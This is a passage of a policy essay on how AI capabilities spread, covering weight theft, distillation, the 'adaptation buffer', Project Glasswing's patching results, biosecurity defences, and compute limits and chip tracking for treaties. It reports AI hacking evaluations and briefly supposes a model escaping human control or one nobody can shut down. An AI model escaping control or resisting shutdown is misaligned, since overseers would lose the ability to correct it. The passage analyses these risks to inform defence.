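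A distilled model learns mainly the skills that appear in the stronger model's outputs. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was much worse than the leading American models at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. American developers block many requests for exploits, so a rival would find few examples to copy. If that explanation is right, a safeguard on a closed model restricts that model's own users and also slows the spread of the blocked skill to other models.

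### Theft

A thief gets a model at once, and may get one that its developer has not released. Copying Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over six hours. RAND found that companies can't yet secure weights against the most capable state hackers, so good security laws may reduce the risk of theft without removing it.

Theft does not always make a model widely available. A government that stole a frontier model would probably keep it secret, and it would need dozens of advanced chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3. A leak by an insider or approved user can spread a model much further. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum.

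### The "Meek Models" result

Gundlach and colleagues argue that small budgets will eventually buy nearly the same performance as huge ones. They call models with small budgets "meek". Their argument starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's errors fall as its developer uses more computing:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of training operations and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. No amount of computing brings the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30% of the loss above that floor, so the leader's extra spending reduces the loss by less and less.

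They then compare two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on a model. One keeps spending $1,000 every year, while the other raises its spending 3.6-fold each year, as the leading companies did between 2010 and 2022. Both benefit from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms. The gap between their models' losses grows at first and peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is only 0.09, although the second developer now spends about $336 million on each model.

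The calculation depends heavily on how fast the returns to computing diminish. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three. The assumption about spending matters less than it seems to. Growth of 3.6-fold a year can't last, since after twenty years the leader would be spending about $113 trillion on one model, roughly the world's annual output. But if spending grows more slowly, the gap closes sooner.

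A more serious weakness is that models with similar loss can differ greatly in ability. Suppose an attack on a network takes 32 steps, and one model gets each step right 99% of the time while another manages 95%. If the steps are independent, the better model completes the attack 72% of the time and the weaker one 19%. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found in their own model that the leaders' advantage lasted longer on tasks with more steps.

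Their formula also describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on data that models generate, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether the result holds for models trained this way. A leader with a larger budget can train its models in skills that appear in no text. Leaders may also keep their best algorithms secret, and then the meek developer would not get the improvements that the calculation assumes.

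The evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 to process a million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), the best have moved closer to the frontier. When Gundlach and colleagues instead compared models by size, a rough guide to training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing. Their result is a good reason to expect cheap models to reach any fixed ability eventually, but it is weaker evidence that they will be nearly as good as the leaders' models when the two compete.

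### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls such adaptation a crucial complement to controls on what models can do.

Estimating a buffer requires choosing a test that represents the capability, then finding when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed it. In a recent example, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models' hacking on three simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the buffer for this level of hacking was about five months. AISI published its comparison on 8 December, so anyone who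 waited for it before preparing would have started five weeks after the buffer ended.

The same method gives a rough forecast. Suppose that in December 2026 a closed model becomes able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. With a lag of four to eight months, an open-weight model could do the same between April and August 2027. If testers need two months to confirm the danger and warn the right people, two to six months remain to prepare. Building a vaccine factory or a new hospital network could take years.

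The buffer could be shorter or longer than forecast. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. The forecast also assumes that nobody steals the first model. The buffer could be longer if an open-weight developer holds back a dangerous model or removes the dangerous skill before publishing it. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured that model's ability to write exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, and users may be able to restore some of the lost ability.

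Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's spread or by learning about the capability sooner. Toner supports limited delays, such as a gap between a closed model and its open-weight equivalents, but thinks trying to prevent spread forever would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. Laws on frontier developers can help most with learning sooner. A state that receives an honest report on a model in internal use could start preparing weeks before the public hears about the model. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to require leading developers to assess what would happen if a new capability spread, and to share what they find.

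The buffer applies to misuse, but Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help against a model that escapes human control, because society has no experience with machines more capable than people.

### How much the newest models matter

The spread of AI capabilities would worry regulators less if the most dangerous attacks always needed the newest models. For hacking, tests from July 2026 support the idea that they do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, then about to become an open-weight model, with the best American models. When asked to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on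 average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can try repeatedly, or attack many companies, does not need a reliable model. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so it resembled the networks of small, poorly protected businesses, and of many hospitals and local governments, more than a bank's.

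Models behind the frontier can also do serious damage. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Lee and Barry had placed the same model six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

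Whether an older model remains dangerous depends on how quickly its targets' defences improve. If defenders use the newest models to find and fix flaws first, the older model's attacks will stop working on the repaired systems. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity but warn that biology may greatly favour attackers. Human bodies can't be patched like software, so a model that can help make a dangerous pathogen remains just as dangerous when a better model comes out.

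Leading companies could also slow diffusion by keeping their best models private. Nobody can distil a model without access to its outputs, and a private lead can be large. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability. But companies need revenue from customers to pay for training, and rivals can still reach the same ability through their own research. Secrecy also gives defenders less time to prepare before a capability spreads if it keeps them from learning what is coming.

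Finally, the computing needed for frontier models may remain limited to a few companies. The leaders have raised their spending faster than smaller developers have, and models as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro come from a small number of well-funded companies. If those companies stopped publishing weights, others would have to wait until they could afford the training themselves, which could take years instead of months. Some have already become less open. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Edwards and Emberson list its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's service.

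Amazon, by contrast, published Ergo's weights on 1 December. As long as one company near the frontier publishes its weights, the others can't preserve the lag by keeping theirs private. Laws can bind Amazon, but American and European regulators have much less power over Moonshot, whose model was three months ahead of Ergo. A regulator planning defences should measure the lag again after each major open-weight release, since a single company's decision can cut it by months.

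## Preparing for capabilities that have already spread

Once anyone can download a capability, rules on frontier developers can't take it back, but a society can still reduce the damage people do with it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, compares this adaptation to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions to limit warming and also build defences against the floods that warming still causes. A resilient society can avoid, withstand and recover from harm that isn't prevented at the source.

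Road safety is an encouraging precedent. Bernardi notes in the essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones and airbags made crashes less deadly, and speed limits, safety campaigns and new attitudes to drink-driving also reduced deaths. But these changes took decades, and AI capabilities now spread within months.

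### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Laws on frontier developers mostly act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- Defence accepts that someone will try, and stops the attempt from succeeding.
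- Remedy accepts that some attempts will succeed, and limits the damage that follows.

For example, if a model writes convincing emails that trick people into revealing their passwords, police can make fraud riskier by catching more fraudsters, email companies can filter the messages, and banks can compensate the victims. Punishment counts as avoidance even though it comes after the crime, because its main value here is to deter others.

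Societies need to keep revising their measures because models and attackers keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe a three-step cycle in which a society identifies and assesses the risks, identifies and assesses possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they worked. It uses what it learns in the next round. The cycle can stall at any step. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

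### A hospital network under attack

A cyberattack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), shows how much harm a failure of defence can do. In March 2021, an employee opened a malicious file attached to an email. According to the accounting firm PwC's independent review, *Conti Cyber Attack on the HSE* (2021), the attackers then spent eight weeks inside the network without being stopped. Antivirus software detected some of their tools, but the HSE had set it to monitor rather than block. On 14 May the attackers encrypted the health service's data, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, without payment, but recovery still took about four months.

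The attackers did not need AI for this. Models can now write such emails in fluent Irish or English and do much of the work inside a network, so less skilled criminals could attempt the same attack. The framework shows where others could have intervened.

| Point in the attack | Measures | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Use: criminals choose a target and send the email | Avoid: pursue ransomware gangs across borders; make ransoms harder to collect | Police, prosecutors, financial regulators |
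| Initial harm: they enter the network and move through it | Defend: require a second login step; divide the network into sections; respond to alerts day and night | Hospital IT staff, software suppliers, the ministry that funds them |
| Impact: hospitals lose records and cancel care | Remedy: keep offline backups; practise working on paper; agree in advance where patients can go | Doctors and nurses, ambulance services, neighbouring hospitals |

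Ireland's state auditor put the cost of responding to the attack at about €102 million. The improvements that followed from PwC's review were estimated to cost €657 million over seven years, or about €94 million a year. On those figures alone, the programme would pay for itself only if it prevented nearly one such attack every year. The comparison leaves out the harm to patients, and the HSE would have had to replace many of its old computers anyway. Still, it explains why a finance ministry might hesitate to fund such a programme. Some measures cost almost nothing, such as setting the antivirus software to block the threats it finds.

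In Ireland, the cycle started only after the attack. A health ministry could start it earlier, when a developer reports that a new model can break into networks. The ministry could hire testers to use the model against a few hospitals with their consent, pay to fix the weaknesses they find, and test again six months later. The ministry would also need a measure of success. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) recommends first defining the outcome of interest, then working out which capacities should affect it. For a hospital, the outcome might be how many days its emergency department can treat patients without computers.

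US Army soldiers plan a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency way to communicate. In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired officer George Franco proposes the same layers of backup for civilian services. He also warns that AI could let attackers hit many regions at once. Emergency plans usually assume that unaffected areas can send help, so a hospital that relies on the one in the next town may have no backup in such an attack.

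### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Defenders got early access to a dangerous capability in April 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company kept it from the public and, on 7 April, announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

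Within weeks, the roughly 50 organisations that first took part had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account.

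Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has the best record of repairs. While testing Mythos, it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined.

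In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new organisations were in over 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme reached well under 1% of them. It started with the right ones, to the extent that a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects everyone who installs it.

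The security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If Schneier is right, the restricted release gave defenders less time than it seemed to, because attackers could already find the same flaws with publicly available models. Mozilla's results suggest a real improvement, although its engineers may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic also cites the AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

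### Why so few flaws are fixed

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone confirms it, writes a patch and installs it on the affected machines. In open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, Anthropic's models have flagged far more possible flaws than are known to have been patched. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), they had flagged 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to 680 projects, including many that no outside firm had checked, and knew of 629 that the projects had patched.

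Developers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, and more than 4,400 had no known patch. Two days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that matched a newer version of Mythos on simulated networks, ending a head start of just under seven months.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts even fewer repairs, at 217, with only 15 added since early September. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, explains the difference. VulnCheck counted the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every flaw for which it knows maintainers have released a fix. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that neither count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly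 fix in their own products. The larger figure is the better estimate for open-source software, but both are too low for the programme as a whole.

Reviewing vulnerability reports takes time that people could spend writing fixes. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models find. The service lets projects request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which moves some of that work to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 that Stenberg assessed, 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). One project isn't enough to establish how accurate the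 reports are overall, but its results show that a 94% success rate among reviewed findings is weak evidence of the accuracy of unreviewed ones.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of the JavaScript projects that websites run on, stopped handling security reports from 17 September to 6 October so that its people could rest. It still monitored for emergencies, but none occurred. Unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). Companies that own their code and pay their engineers patch flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source projects patched in seven months.

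A software patch doesn't protect a machine until someone installs it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit is 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The two companies studied different data, but their figures together suggest that a typical organisation stays exposed for more than two months after attacks begin. Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed just 26% of the known exploited flaws detected on their systems (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

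Finding software flaws faster can make things worse for a while, because attackers can use published fixes to develop attacks. If software makers release five times as many fixes and hospitals install them no faster, attackers get more openings.

The number of unpatched flaws overstates the danger, though. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) at Microsoft found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two. Perhaps most were of little use to criminals, or developers fixed the useful ones in time. AI also appeared in only 8% of the incidents that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*), although investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used it.

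Defenders with little time should first fix the flaws that attackers can reach and are likely to use. They also need protections that work until a flaw is fixed, such as a second login step and good records of who did what on the network. Paying people to review volunteer software projects, or funding software that updates itself, would now do more good than finding another 10,000 flaws.

### Biological threats

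Human vulnerability to engineered diseases can't be patched like a software flaw, so preparation has to work in other ways. Making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommend making the steps after obtaining information harder, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

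The best-known measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories routinely buy made to order from specialist companies. A company that screens compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences, checks who the customer is, and has an expert review doubtful cases. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen their orders. The group says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making synthetic DNA.

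That figure measures how much of the industry has promised to screen, not how many dangerous orders it would catch. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that good screening should have stopped, and 36 of 38 companies filled them. Screening software also needs updates. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs missed them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix, after which the programs caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

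Most countries let companies that sell synthetic DNA decide whether to screen orders. In 2024, the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that policy, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by law.

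If screening fails, the next defence is to notice the outbreak early. If infections double every three days, a warning that comes 12 days sooner arrives when there are a sixteenth as many cases. Sewage is a good place to look because infected people shed traces of a virus whether or not they see a doctor. The US wastewater monitoring system covered roughly 40% of the population in 2025, but most of its tests look for particular known diseases. To notice a new one, laboratories have to read all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more. In its 2026 budget, the Trump administration proposed cutting the system's funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

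Protective equipment works before anyone has identified the disease. In March 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, which filter out most airborne particles. Health officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year, nearly 300 times as many. Reusable respirators would make the gap much easier to close. If one costs $40 and lasts ten years, equipping 20 million health workers would cost $800 million, or $80 million a year.

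Vaccines are the last defence to arrive, and even the first covid vaccine, which set a speed record, was authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. With an adaptation buffer of only a few months, a country has to build its laboratories, stockpiles and factories before it knows which capability it is preparing for.

### Restriction or resilience

Governments have to divide limited money and attention between such preparations and keeping dangerous models out of circulation. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the second approach, nonproliferation, is brittle because it relies on "a single chokepoint". One discovery that makes training much cheaper would defeat it, and the damage would be greater if the country had neglected its other defences. Resilience spreads protection across thousands of organisations, so no single failure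 removes all of it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to what enforcement would require. To keep capabilities from spreading permanently, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps control where researchers travel. They want supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. They note that the US government once tried to limit strong encryption because criminals might use it, and that the same technology later made online banking possible. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been free for years and became standard tools for defenders.

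The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson. By its account, Thompson agrees that AI will change the economy slowly but disagrees with the essay about AI's risks. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities surprise even its developers. That could justify extraordinary government action to keep some products off the market. The argument has some force against resilience in particular, since a hospital can't prepare for an ability that nobody has foreseen.

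Critics can also use Kapoor and Narayanan's reasoning against them. The two expect AI to transform the economy slowly because organisations take years to change how they work. That slow pace protects people's jobs, but it also delays their defences, because hospitals and water companies have to change how they work before they are safer. Attackers don't have to make such changes, as the essay acknowledges.

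Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this. They expect a difficult transition in which schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They blame politics for the neglect of resilience. Building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, and voters may find it satisfying to see the burden fall on the companies that created the risk.

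In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani to launch STABL, a research organisation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts responses by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives see the power and ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Others see the obstacles and want to protect existing institutions from change. The missing quadrant is for people who take both seriously and want to reform institutions so that they can cope.

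The essay calls resilience "the most neglected component today" and proposes putting it at the centre of "a broad portfolio of defenses". That position is easier to defend than choosing only restriction or only resilience. Project Glasswing combined the two when Anthropic restricted a model to give defenders time. The results support both sides. The restriction lasted only months, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict, and the defenders could not do enough in that time, as their critics would predict.

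### Where resilience fails

Defence is hardest when attackers can keep trying with little effort, as they could against Calder's original safeguard. Attackers can also choose their victims. If 99% of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States had excellent security, about 60 would still be easy targets. Spreading defences across many organisations removes the single point of failure, but it also means the least prepared get hurt first.

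Defenders have a cost advantage when one repair protects everybody. Mozilla, for example, can fix a flaw once and send the update to every Firefox user. The cost advantage shifts to attackers when each potential victim has to pay separately, as hospitals do when they replace old equipment that no supplier will update.

Repair can also be too slow if new harm arrives before it is finished. Ireland's hospitals were able to recover over four months because they were attacked only once. A second attack during that time would have hit a health service with exhausted staff and some systems not yet restored. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them.

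Some harms allow no recovery. Remedy is possible only if enough people and institutions survive to carry it out, and compensation cannot help the dead. A society therefore has to rely on avoidance and defence against an engineered pandemic or a model that nobody can shut down. Delaying a capability's spread matters much more for these risks than for fraud, where banks can refund victims and improve their checks.

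### Resilience measures that need rules

Many resilience measures depend on regulation, though mostly of companies other than AI developers. For example, a DNA company that screens orders carefully has to pay experts and may lose impatient customers to a competitor that doesn't. Similar competitive pressure made Anthropic's promise to pause hard to keep. A law that binds every DNA seller would remove this disadvantage wherever it applies. It would also use a chokepoint, since far fewer companies sell synthetic DNA than can run an AI model. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is therefore strongest against chokepoints that are disappearing, which could happen to DNA synthesis if more laboratories make their own DNA on desktop machines.

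Hospitals have a similar reason to spend too little on security, because patients and neighbouring hospitals bear much of the harm from an attack. In January 2025, the US health department proposed rules that would require healthcare organisations to use a second login step and to plan for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. It estimated that the rules would cost the sector about $9 billion in the first year. Small rural hospitals may be unable to pay their share, so a mandate without funding could lead some to comply only on paper or to close.

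Software makers decide how long customers get security fixes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to provide security updates for as long as they support a product, usually at least five years. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. The Act largely exempts volunteers, which is sensible because a legal deadline would not give Stenberg more time to fix flaws.

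Preparation also depends on early warning, which laws on frontier developers can provide. Bailey argues that the US government was surprised by Mythos because it has no reliable way to anticipate new capabilities, and wants agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to get such models sooner. The June 2026 executive order set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. But Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back and decided who received it first. No law required it to do either, and the next developer with such a model could release it to everyone on the same day.

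## Developers abroad and international agreements

The next developer to build a model like Mythos may be in another country. A government can make foreign developers obey its rules mainly when they want something in its own country, usually customers.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made some of the changes the authority wanted, and restored access within about a month. In January 2025, the authority issued a similar order to DeepSeek, which had claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its R1 model.

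The EU's AI Act also covers models offered for download, because the Commission's guidelines treat publishing weights in an online repository as placing a model on the market. But a developer with no sales or property in Europe can ignore a fine, and an order to withdraw a model does not delete the copies people already have. State projects are even harder to regulate. The Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, and a foreign army doesn't need to sell its models in Europe. Regulators also can't question a secret project they don't know exists.

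When a company does want customers in a strictly regulated market, that market's rules can influence what it sells everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", because companies often find it cheaper to follow EU rules worldwide than to make two versions of a product. The effect is limited by how much the market is worth to the company. Suppose Marlow, the hypothetical developer, makes $1 billion a year in profit from Europe. It will accept a rule that costs it $200 million, but if obeying would delay its worldwide release and cost $2 billion, it will release elsewhere first. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

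### Whether strict rules push development abroad

Opponents of strict rules argue that these rules move dangerous work to countries with weaker ones. The simplest version of this argument, that companies will relocate, has little support. A developer that moved from California to Dubai would still be subject to EU and New York law if it kept selling its models in those places. Research on pollution rules also suggests that few companies move. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed this research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and found that strict rules had small short-term effects on trade, jobs and the location of factories.

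AI developers also need huge numbers of chips, and most AI chips are outside China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI data to attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 6%, to China, though smuggling probably makes the true share higher.

A more serious worry is that regulated developers stay where they are and lose their lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower does its own research and also copies the leader. Copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up. The leader can therefore pause briefly without losing its lead, but not indefinitely. Some domestic limits on the pace of development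 also raised the worldwide risk of catastrophe in the model, because they let the follower catch up just as AI systems became most dangerous. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate any country's position.

A rule's effect on a developer's lead depends on what the rule delays. If a safety check postpones each public release by two weeks while research continues, the developer stays two weeks behind its own schedule, however many models it releases. If the check also stops staff from using each new model in their research, a developer that makes three models a year would fall six weeks further behind each year. Incident reports delay neither releases nor research. Security rules may even protect the lead by preventing theft, which makes models harder for rivals to copy.

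The competition argument is therefore weak against current laws but much stronger against a long pause by one country. A country that wants strict limits needs its rivals to accept them too.

### Choosing a limit

An international agreement could bind developers that no single market's rules can reach. It would need a defined limit, ways to detect and respond to breaches, and a reason for states to stay in.

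Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals, four of which set a limit on training computation. The strictest is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues. The other three come from Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The table shows how many Nvidia H100 chips could reach each limit in 100 days if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The last column applies the limits to Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, two models of about equal ability, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training computation.

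| Ban on training above | Proposed by | Chips needed to reach the limit in 100 days | Models the ban would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues | About 290 | Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 |
| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | About 2,900 | Grok 4 |
| 10²⁷ operations | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | About 290,000 | Neither |

Any fixed limit also weakens over time. If better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times more effective every year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, about 17 of the same chips could match a run of 10²⁵ operations in five years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

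### Tracking chips

New chips are the easiest to count. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre.

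Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Smugglers have evaded American export controls on AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they took chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power for AI. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

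Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a long supply chain and said Nvidia had not knowingly broken any export rule. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also describes his account of one customer, Megaspeed. Nvidia had tried to check the chips it shipped to Megaspeed, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want every box inspected. Nvidia then stopped selling to the company, although it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

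The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to verify where their chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to do this: inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. To check a location by signal, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network delays could also have caused it.

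A smuggler could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and answer location checks from a different machine. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large-scale smuggling, because smugglers would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it.

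Inspections would not need new technology, but the wording of the bill could weaken them. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random. A customer who knows the date can move the chips back before the audit. People who know about smuggling may be a better source of information. In May, the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill to encourage whistleblowers to report smuggling, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

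### Inspecting data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

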